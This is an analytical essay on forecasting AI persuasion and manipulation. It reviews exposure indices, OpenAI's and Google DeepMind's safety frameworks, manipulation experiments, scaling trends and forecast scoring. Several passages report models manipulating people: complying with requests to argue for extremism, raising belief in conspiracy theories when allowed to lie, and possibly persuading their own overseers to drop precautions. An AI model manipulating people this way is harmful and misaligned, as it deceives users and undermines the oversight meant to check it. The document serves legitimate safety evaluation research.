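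The indices can also be credited with an early success. Telemarketers topped Frey and Osborne's list a decade before chatbots could hold a decent conversation. Anyone who had asked what a machine capable of a telemarketer's job could do would have thought of automated persuasion on a huge scale.

The 0.99 probability of automation for telemarketers was a poor warning about machine persuasion, though. Hand sewers and watch repairers had the same probability, and few people would have seen a threat in automating those jobs. Frey and Osborne also gave the wrong reason for the telemarketers' score, saying that the job doesn't require much social intelligence. A reader who accepted this explanation would have worried about telemarketers' jobs and felt reassured about machine persuasion.

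Some exposure indices were never meant to forecast capabilities. Eloundou and colleagues set out to measure time savings, so it is hard to blame them for failing to predict what AI would be able to do. They also warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if most work can't be broken down into tasks. It is fairer to criticize Frey and Osborne, who did expect the social barrier to last a decade or two.

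The reply also doesn't solve the practical problem, because readers can still draw conclusions that the builders never endorsed. False reassurance is probably a greater risk than a missed warning. Someone who sees a low score for mediators may conclude that machines can't manipulate people, when the score may only reflect a rule about live interaction in the rating instructions.

### What a redesign could repair

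| Fault | Possible repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Publish a separate score for each skill | Skills missing from the list |
| Snapshot | Re-rate the same tasks every few months, with the same raters | Ratings that lag behind the technology |
| Raters' beliefs | Replace opinions with test results | Somebody has to run the tests first |
| Lawful jobs only | Add harmful tasks, such as fraud | Somebody has to think of the harm first |
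| Time saved | Score the expected harm | The result is no longer an exposure index |

The problems with averaging and with the snapshot are easy to fix, and Lund and colleagues similarly call for measures that researchers update, version and validate. Replacing opinions with test results takes more work and makes the index dependent on the tests. The index could then be used to spread a warning to people who don't read AI research, but only after the tests had revealed the danger.

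Lund and colleagues also recommend combining indices, because Frank and colleagues predicted unemployment much better with five of them than with any one. Combining indices helps when each contributes different information, but it would do little to warn of a dangerous capability, because none of the five has a score for fraud and averaging them can't add one.

The last two faults are inherent to exposure indices, because an index weights each task by its place in paid work, while a warning system has to weight it by the damage it could do. Replacing the jobs with harmful acts and the hours with expected losses would turn the index into what AI developers call a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm.

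### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI developers assess danger by starting with the harm and working back to the capability. In 2023 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four risks to track in its models, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each had a scale from "low" to "critical". For persuasion, "critical" meant a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

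The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion that April. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
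4. Nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, at that scale or for that cost.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not, though it didn't go through the criteria one by one. It argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, such as labelling the origin of AI-made content. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the company would do instead, including investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

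Persuasion seems to do well on at least one criterion, ease of measurement. It is easier to measure than the ability to help build a biological weapon, because researchers can safely let a model try to persuade volunteers but can't safely let it help them make a pathogen. Persuasion could also meet the fourth criterion, since propaganda is old but a tireless personal persuader for every voter would have been unaffordable in 2021.

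Persuasion is difficult to assess for severity and speed. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no obvious place for a stolen election, because the damage doesn't show up directly as deaths or financial losses. Opinions usually shift slowly, which leaves time to respond, but a country can't easily rerun an election if voters later learn that a chatbot misled them.

Persuasion is also absent from OpenAI's list of "research categories", which covers risks that need more study but don't yet meet the criteria. It does appear within another risk, "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI defines to include successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving away access or information. A model that persuaded an employee to reveal a password would therefore matter under the framework as part of a cyberattack.

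### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and announced a new capability threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

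The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps that wording but still calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It recommends the same level of protection against model theft as for the thresholds on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind decided against stricter and more costly security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

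Unlike an exposure index, this arrangement could in principle do everything a warning has to do. It names the capability, and the company tests each new frontier model before its first release. The company also sets a lower "alert threshold" to catch models that are getting close, and it can trace an alarm to a particular test. The weak point is the definition, since people could disagree for a long time about what counts as "substantially".

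### What the manipulation tests found

The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this threshold (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 participants in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given optional manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers compared how far opinions moved and how many people were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

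They expressed the comparison as an odds ratio. If 40 percent of the chatbot group signed and 30 percent of the flashcard group did, the odds ratio would be

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 1.56

and a ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but not by enough to come near the alert threshold. It used manipulative cues more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro without being significantly more effective.

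This is decent evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was not spectacularly good at manipulating people, but weaker evidence that it was no better than its predecessor. Even if 421 people had talked to each model and about 30 percent had signed, a difference of up to 6 percentage points could easily have been due to chance.

The test also can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that changed minds with good arguments would score as highly as one that did it by exploiting people's fears. And because the flashcards weren't interactive, part of the chatbot's advantage may come from the conversation itself. A comparison group with human persuaders would have made the results easier to interpret.

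In March, Google DeepMind (2026) published a larger account of its method, which distinguishes how successfully a model manipulates people (efficacy) from how often it tries (propensity). The researchers randomly assigned participants to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering by an AI, or a comparison group without AI.

Propensity matters because a persuasive model that refuses to promote terrorism is less dangerous than a less persuasive one that complies. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without being jailbroken.

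That result is hard to reconcile with Google's report, in which outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies. The testers used an earlier version of the model and may have defined "overtly harmful" differently. Whatever the explanation, a company could conclude from the efficacy test that a model is safe enough even though it will still argue for nearly anything.

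Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, more than it devotes to cybersecurity. But the headings in its chapter on safeguards against misuse cover cyberattacks and weapons, not manipulation.

### The European code and the position in late 2026

Regulation led OpenAI to address persuasion again. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says the company contributed to the code and endorsed it. In May 2026, thirteen months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how it complies with the code and with a Californian law on frontier AI.

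OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework also sets a far lower bar for severe harm than the company's other framework does, since it counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion.

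OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other risks, but no tiers for manipulation. It says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that many of the dangers are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as watching for misuse after release. The older framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

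As of late 2026, Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation that it calls exploratory, and OpenAI recognises the risk but has no threshold for it. Neither company relies on an exposure score. It is also hard for forecasters to predict when models will cross a threshold that nobody has settled or defined precisely.

### Whether persuasion is a severe risk at all

Those who doubt that persuasion belongs beside biological weapons usually accept that it can do harm, but they argue that the harm is of a different kind. A pathogen can kill thousands before anyone reacts, whereas propaganda has to persuade people one at a time, in competition with family, newspapers and other propaganda. A company can't tell from testing a model whether someone will use it for a fake grassroots campaign, but it can look for the campaign's accounts once they are active. On this view, a fixed threshold for persuasion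 would take attention away from deadlier risks.

Some of this has experimental support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. When the model had promoted the theory, a later correction reversed the effect. An instruction to give only accurate information made the model much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. People who had heard the case against a theory wrote much better mock social media posts afterwards, while hearing the case for it had little effect on their posts.

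The same experiments also provide the best evidence for the other side. When the models were allowed to lie, they could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who were misled also rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward than those who had heard the truth. Corrections worked, but the researchers made sure that people received them, and a fraudster's victim or the target of a covert campaign may never get one.

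The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to dropping persuasion altogether. Writing mainly about OpenAI's treatment of autonomous AI, Mowshowitz also called it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". This argument applies at least as well to persuasion, since a very persuasive system might do harm in ways nobody has described yet, including by talking its own overseers out of their precautions. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also singled out the removal, although some observers praised OpenAI for publishing a clearer framework.

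Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish outcome harms, such as lost savings or a damaged democracy, from process harms, which occur when a model bypasses someone's ability to reason, regardless of the outcome. Their threshold counts only outcome harms. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it has no bad consequences for them will find both companies' definitions too narrow.

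The rest depends largely on whether monitoring works. OpenAI can watch for influence operations on its own service, but not on a model run privately, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring after release. It also weakens the case for thresholds, because those OpenAI or Google set for their own models do not bind whoever publishes the next open model. Testing before release would still show what the best models can do, which would give others some warning of what small models may do later.

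## Methods for forecasting persuasion and negotiation ability

Researchers can test a model only after it has been built. To forecast abilities earlier, people have asked AI researchers when they expect machines to reach them, convened panels, extrapolated trends and rated machines on general scales. Few of these forecasts were about persuasion, and the largest surveys had no questions about negotiation. Much of the forecasting record therefore covers related skills, such as telephone banking.

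### Researchers' dates for sales and telephone work

Grace et al. (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Each respondent gave three date-probability pairs for each milestone. Grace et al. fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and used the year in which the average reached 50 percent as the forecast. The resulting forecasts were that machines would do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people by 2031, and would handle telephone banking as well as human operators, "without annoying customers more than humans", in 8.2 years, or around 2024.

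Neither milestone is a clean test of persuasion, because shop assistants also fetch stock and fold shirts, and most people who phone their bank want a new card or an answer to a question. The 2016 survey had 32 narrower milestones like the banking one, including laundry, poker and pop songs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023 and expanded the list to 39 milestones, none of which is about persuading people or negotiating with them.

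AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did not record when researchers expected persuasive machines to arrive. This is an odd omission, because the researchers were clearly worried about persuasion. Of the 1,345 who rated a list of possible dangers over the next thirty years, 79 percent considered the manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern.

The forecast date for retail sales also depends heavily on how respondents were asked for it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used this job as an example when reanalysing the 2023 data. Half the respondents were asked for the year in which the chance of automation would reach 50 percent, and about 85 percent of them named 2043 or earlier. The other half were asked for the chance of automation by 2043, and their median answer was 50 percent. The two questions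 are logically equivalent, but the first produced earlier forecasts.

A headline date such as 2031 hides wide disagreement, even among people who answered the same question. The middle half of the probabilities for 2043 ran from 30 to 90 percent. In 2016, the median forecast for retail sales was 20.2 years among researchers who had taken their first degree in North America and 10 years among those who had studied in Asia.

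### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check some of the earlier answers. Levermore (2023) graded the 32 narrow milestones in February 2023, using a Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21.

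That score is better than it looks, because the researchers had a fair idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. Multiplying or dividing all their waiting times by 1.5 also made it worse. By Levermore's count, the forecasts implied that AI would have reached about nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. AI had progressed faster in writing and coding than the researchers expected, and more slowly in robotics and games. Forecasts of persuasion by text could therefore also be too late, which is a more worrying error than being too early.

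For telephone banking, by contrast, the researchers who had to name a year gave a median of six years, or 2022, for an even chance, but Levermore judged the milestone unmet. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the same list separately and reached the same result. The median came from only 16 people, whose answers ranged from one year to thirty, according to a breakdown in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

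The miss hardly affected the overall score because of how Levermore handled the probabilities. The median researcher had put a 10 percent chance on three years and a 50 percent chance on six. Levermore checked the forecasts at 5.5 years and rounded down to the last stated probability, so the telephone banking forecast counted as 10 percent, with an error of 0.10² = 0.01. Linear interpolation between the two answers gives 43 percent and an error of 0.19. Levermore discloses the rounding, which usually made the forecasters look worse, but the score for a single milestone can still depend more on the grader's method than on the forecast.

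The bigger problem is that researchers' forecasts can change suddenly. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, their combined date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it jumped to 2047. Dates for narrower tasks moved by only one year on average, so the surveys are probably more reliable on specific tasks than on AI in general. But they didn't collect a specific forecast for persuasion, so there is none to check.

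### McKinsey's dates for social and emotional skills

The consultancy McKinsey came closer to asking the right question when it broke about 800 occupations into 2,000 activities and matched these to the capabilities they require (Kane, 2017, *A future that works*). Three of these capabilities are social and emotional sensing, reasoning and output, which roughly mean noticing what people feel, working out what it implies and responding suitably.

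McKinsey also estimated when technology would reach the median human level in each. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* sets the estimates of 2017 beside those of 2023:

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 |
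| Natural-language understanding | 2055 | 2025 |

In 2017, McKinsey expected social and emotional output to take 31 years, until 2048, but by 2023 it had moved the date forward to 2031. One of these forecasts must be badly wrong, and the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is the first. McKinsey changed the date after generative AI had appeared, so anyone relying on its forecasts would have had no advance warning.

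Even the dates McKinsey gave in 2023 look late for text, given the quiz experiment of early 2025. The 2031 date may still prove right for social output as a whole, which covers much more than typing, including tone of voice and behaviour in a meeting. But the forecast states no test, so almost any result in 2031 could count as a hit or a miss.

### Panels that answer more than once

When a survey's respondents change from one round to the next, it can't show whether a shift in the results came from people changing their minds or from different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, instead questions the same experts repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says this may help separate real updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new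 evidence. The review also describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then revise their own. It cites a count of 13 Delphi studies of AI between 2014 and 2024.

Asking the same people repeatedly is useful because it builds a record of each person's forecasts. If someone's predicted dates jump after every product launch, readers can give them less weight. But panelists who revise their forecasts together may be reading the same news, and Delphi rounds encourage people to converge whether or not the group is right.

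Organisers also have to decide how to combine the answers, and the choice matters most when somebody is very confident. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster gives an event 1 percent and another gives it 10 percent, so the ordinary average is 5.5 percent. If the first forecaster drops to 0.1 percent, the average falls only to 5.05 percent, whereas taking the geometric mean of the odds lowers the combined forecast from 3.2 percent to 1.0 percent. The geometric method is better if extreme forecasters have good reason to be confident, and worse if they are overconfident. For a dangerous capability, the ordinary average is probably safer, because a single person who is sure that nothing will happen cannot bring it to zero.

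In 2024, Mary Phuong and co-authors at Google DeepMind published a set of dangerous-capability tests, some of them on persuasion and deception, and had professional forecasters predict when models would reach particular scores. This avoids McKinsey's problem because the test defines the event being forecast, but it works only if somebody keeps running the same test. Google DeepMind's published manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro used a different design, comparing a chatbot with flashcards, so its results cannot show whether the 2024 forecasts were right.

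### Model size and the predicted ceiling

Grace and colleagues acknowledged in their 2016 survey paper that experts have a poor forecasting record in at least one field, politics, where a long-running study had found them less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. For persuasion, the obvious extrapolation is from model size.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), gives the details. Each of the 25,982 participants read a message from a model, a message by human researchers, or nothing, and then gave their opinion. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside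 a neural network), moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points.

The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. A tenfold increase is 2.3 such units, so it adds

1.26 × 2.30 = 2.9 points

with a margin of error from 1.5 to 4.3. Each extra point therefore costs far more than the last one. The leading models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human messages.

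Hackenburg et al. predicted that the gains from size would soon run out, at about 12 points. A logarithmic curve never levels off, so their argument depends on a second finding. They scored each message for whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The largest models already had perfect scores, so making them larger could not raise their scores further.

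The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the analysis was not preregistered and a coarse score of 0 to 3 can't measure how good an argument is. But the forecast has held up reasonably well. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a gap of 3.6 points. The single message therefore had an effect of about 7 points (3.6 / 0.52), well below the ceiling, although the audience and the issues were different.

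The trend was sound, but reading the 2024 paper as a forecast of AI persuasion in general would still have been badly misleading. As the paper makes clear, the ceiling applied to single messages from models not trained to persuade. The danger lay in conversation, which the paper didn't measure, and companies were already selling chatbots that could reply to users.

### A projection and its misses

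The later study's slope for conversations was 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a margin of error from 1.07 to 2.13. To see how well this works as a forecast, start from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 8.62 points. The projection for another model is

E = 8.62 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the other model's computing power and C₀ is GPT-4o's. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times as much. The logarithm of 5.5 is 0.74, so the projected effect is 8.62 + 1.59 × 0.74 = 9.8 points. Repeating the sum with slopes of 1.07 and 2.13 gives a range from 9.4 to 10.2.

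| Model | Computing power compared with GPT-4o | Projected effect | Range from the slope | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 times | 9.8 | 9.4 to 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3-beta | 12.2 times | 10.3 | 9.8 to 10.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | the same | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

All three measured effects fall outside the range. The average miss is 1.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for a forecast of no change. Three models are too few to reject the method, but this was an easy test because the slope was estimated partly from these same models.

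The ranges are too narrow because they include only the uncertainty about the slope. They leave out measurement error, guesswork about how large the commercial models are and, above all, differences in post-training. A projection from computing power predicts no gain between the two versions of GPT-4o, but the newer one led by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. To get the same gain from computing power, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times as much (3.5 / 1.59 = 2.2, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160). Given the slope's margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from 44 to 1,900 times.

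It would be better to plot the trend against a measure that post-training also changes. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto extracted a few general measures of capability from the benchmark scores of many public models. They used these measures to predict performance on more complex work, including tasks for AI agents. A forecaster could try the same for persuasion if enough models had been given the same persuasion test. This might not work, because a company can tune a chatbot's conversational style without raising its scores in mathematics or coding.

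### Ratings on a general scale

Some researchers rate machines and tasks on a common scale, so that one rating can apply to many kinds of work. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have nine scales that run from level 1 to level 5, where 5 is equivalent to human ability. The OECD put the AI of the time at level 2 on the social interaction scale.

That rating is hard to reconcile with the persuasion experiments of the same year, but the scale largely measures something else. Social interaction includes reading emotions, remembering people and behaving well in company, and a machine could be poor at all three and still win an argument by text. Level 2 may have been a reasonable summary of social ability, but it would have been falsely reassuring about persuasion because a single rating, like an average over a job's tasks, can hide high ability in one area.

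Lexin Zhou and co-authors built a more detailed system, called ADeLe, in 2025. They rated thousands of test questions on 18 scales, each measuring how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge. One of the scales covers understanding other people's minds. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly by comparing the model's abilities with the question's demands. The predictions were right about 88 percent of the time for models such as GPT-4o.

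ADeLe's accuracy is impressive, but it should be compared with a simple baseline. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80 percent of the time. ADeLe also predicts performance only on questions that have right answers. Whether a hesitant tenant signs a lease depends on the tenant as well as the message, so the demands of the task change with the audience. Extending the method to persuasion would mean rating audiences too, for instance by how firmly they hold their opinions, and checking the predictions against real conversations.

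### Re-scoring jobs from published evidence

The exposure index could also be repaired. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that scores should be based on outside evidence rather than a language model's memory, with reasoning that others can inspect. They also want researchers to redo the scores regularly.

To show that this is feasible, they collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, and 19,000 academic abstracts. A search program retrieved the most relevant items for each task in O*NET. Three open-weight models then used these items and O*NET's description of the working conditions to label the task with an updated version of the 2023 rubric.

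The evidence made the labels much more stable. Raising the language model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of the labels without evidence, but less than 1.6 percent with it. Five people from the research group also compared labels in 200 cases where the two methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1 percent of cases and the other in 24.3 percent, though the raters agreed only moderately with one another.

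Mouchel and his co-authors also point out that the new scores correlate more strongly with how people use Claude. This argument is weaker, because usage measures adoption, and the usage index in their comparison already includes the 2023 ratings as a filter.

The abstracts come from work on AI, labour and economics, but psychologists and political scientists run most persuasion experiments, so the search could easily miss the study in which AI beat elite debaters. Even if the search found that study, a model could still have to enter a zero for persuasion, however good the evidence, because the rubric has the same rule on live interaction as the team's other 2026 index.

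Both faults can be fixed, and re-scoring from evidence is clearly better than prompting a model for scores without it. But re-scoring could only have corrected the record on persuasion in 2025, and could not have predicted AI's persuasive ability in 2023.

### A procedure for one capability

A better forecast would start with one narrow capability and a test that anyone could repeat. Take the ability to change strangers' opinions on policy in a text conversation. (Getting people to act needs a separate test, because the petition experiments found almost no relationship between the two effects.)

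*A forecast needs a defined outcome and human baseline.* The outcome could be the average change in opinion on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group. The baseline could be trained debaters, paid by results. A lead of at least 3 points over them would count as exceeding human ability. The definition should also specify how long the conversation lasts, whether people know they are talking to an AI, and whether the AI may write faster than a person can. Speed matters because the AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when researchers slowed it down.

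*Testers should evaluate each new model and try hard to bring out its best performance.* In the 2025 experiments, the plain instruction to use facts worked best, while moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with good theoretical support, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Further training on 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. Nobody could reliably have predicted which method would work best, so testers should try several, choose the best and measure it again on new participants. Without the second measurement, a method that scored well by luck would make the model look better than it is.

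Forecasts should include probabilities and dates so that they can be scored. An example is "There is a 30 percent chance that a model will lead elite debaters by 3 points in a published experiment by the end of 2026." A claim such as "AI may soon become highly persuasive" can never be proved wrong, because it gives neither a probability nor a date.

*Score the forecasts.* Suppose that two forecasters had answered four questions of this kind in early 2025. Their probabilities below are invented, but the outcomes are those of the 2026 experiment with elite debaters:

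| Will AI lead by at least 3 points over... | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | Yes (8.2) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Yes (5.6) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Elite debaters | Yes (4.6) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Coached debaters, at human speed and length | No (0.0) | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Forecaster A's Brier score is

(0.10² + 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.30²) / 4 = 0.44 / 4 = 0.11

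and forecaster B's, who thought of persuasion as a barrier, is

(0.60² + 0.80² + 0.90² + 0.05²) / 4 = 1.81 / 4 = 0.45

B would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. But one experiment settled all four questions, so the scores reflect something close to a single event. Establishing that A is the better forecaster would take dozens of questions, settled by separate experiments. A question without a result, such as whether AI would win in a spoken debate, should stay open, because counting it as a "no" would improve sceptics' scores only because no one had run the study.

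One method is to state in advance what evidence would overturn a supposed bottleneck. For example, someone who scores persuasion by message as zero in an exposure index could promise to withdraw that score if two independent experiments find that a model, openly identified as AI, does at least as well as trained persuaders. The condition has to test the skill itself. A condition written in 2013 would probably have required passing a Turing test, but a machine can fail that test and still persuade people.

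Researchers should back-test a forecasting method before trusting it, by applying it to past years using only what people knew then. The projection from GPT-4o is a rough example, though its slope should have come only from models released earlier. Researchers should also avoid using hindsight to choose the questions. If they ask only about capabilities that did arrive, the forecaster who most readily predicts progress will score best. The list should include things that people expected but that didn't happen on time, such as telephone banking by 2022.

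The same steps would work for bargaining, with the share of the gains as the outcome. A fair test would assign roles at random, which PieArena's property sale did not do. It would also hide each side's limits from the other and include a group in which people bargain with people. Mediation would need a separate test in which the parties have something to lose.

### What it would cost

The main expense is people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a tester needs about

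n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

participants in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to be detected. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the difference is 3, n is 15.7 × 625 / 9, or about 1,100. With one group for the model, one for the human persuaders and one as a control, that makes 3,300 people. At £4 each, they would cost about £13,000 for every model, before paying any debaters. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many people. Asking for opinions beforehand and adjusting for them would reduce the numbers, perhaps by half or more.

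Such a study costs little compared with training a leading model, but it costs a lot for a university department that wants to test every release. The human persuaders are the hardest part to repeat, because testers must recruit, train and pay them each time. Testers could instead include one old model in every round. If the old model's effect drops from 9 points to 7, the audience has probably become harder to persuade, and testers can adjust the comparison with the original human persuaders. This adjustment could be wrong, because people might grow wary of machines without growing wary of each other. Testing a new group of human persuaders every year or two would reveal that.

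Strong elicitation also creates a risk, because it means finding out how to make a chatbot as persuasive as possible, and a published method would be useful to propagandists. Partly for safety reasons, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided training models to persuade in their 2024 study, and they accepted that their estimates might be too low as a result. Testers can publish the scores and withhold the trained models and best prompts, but then outsiders can't fully check the results.

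### Sudden gains

The most serious objection to extrapolation is that dangerous abilities may appear without a prior trend. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which lists persuasion and manipulation among dangerous capabilities, notes that leading models display new capabilities that are "often unforeseen by their developers". Extrapolation will not predict an ability that is close to zero in one model and far above the human level in the next.

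Tracking the skills that a capability depends on won't predict every surprise, but it makes some of them less sudden. In a small example from the single-message study, models persuaded people if they reliably completed the task, but not if their messages were often incoherent or off topic. A forecaster who tracked only the weakest models' persuasion scores would have seen no effect and then a jump. Also tracking whether the models could write a coherent page on a set topic would have given some warning.

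A forecaster can also allow for jumps without knowing when they will come. Suppose that one major release in five brings a large, unexpected gain in persuasion. The chance of at least one such gain in the next four releases is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

so a forecast based on the smooth trend alone would be far too confident. The figure of one in five is invented, and the real rate is unknown because so few models have taken the same persuasion test. Regular testing would supply it.

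Tests are still useful when a forecast fails completely, because a tester will still detect an unexpected jump in ability when the model arrives. But the time to prepare is lost, and how much depends on when the testing happens. Testing only when a product gets a new name would be too slow. The more persuasive GPT-4o was an update to a model already on sale, and OpenAI didn't change the name.
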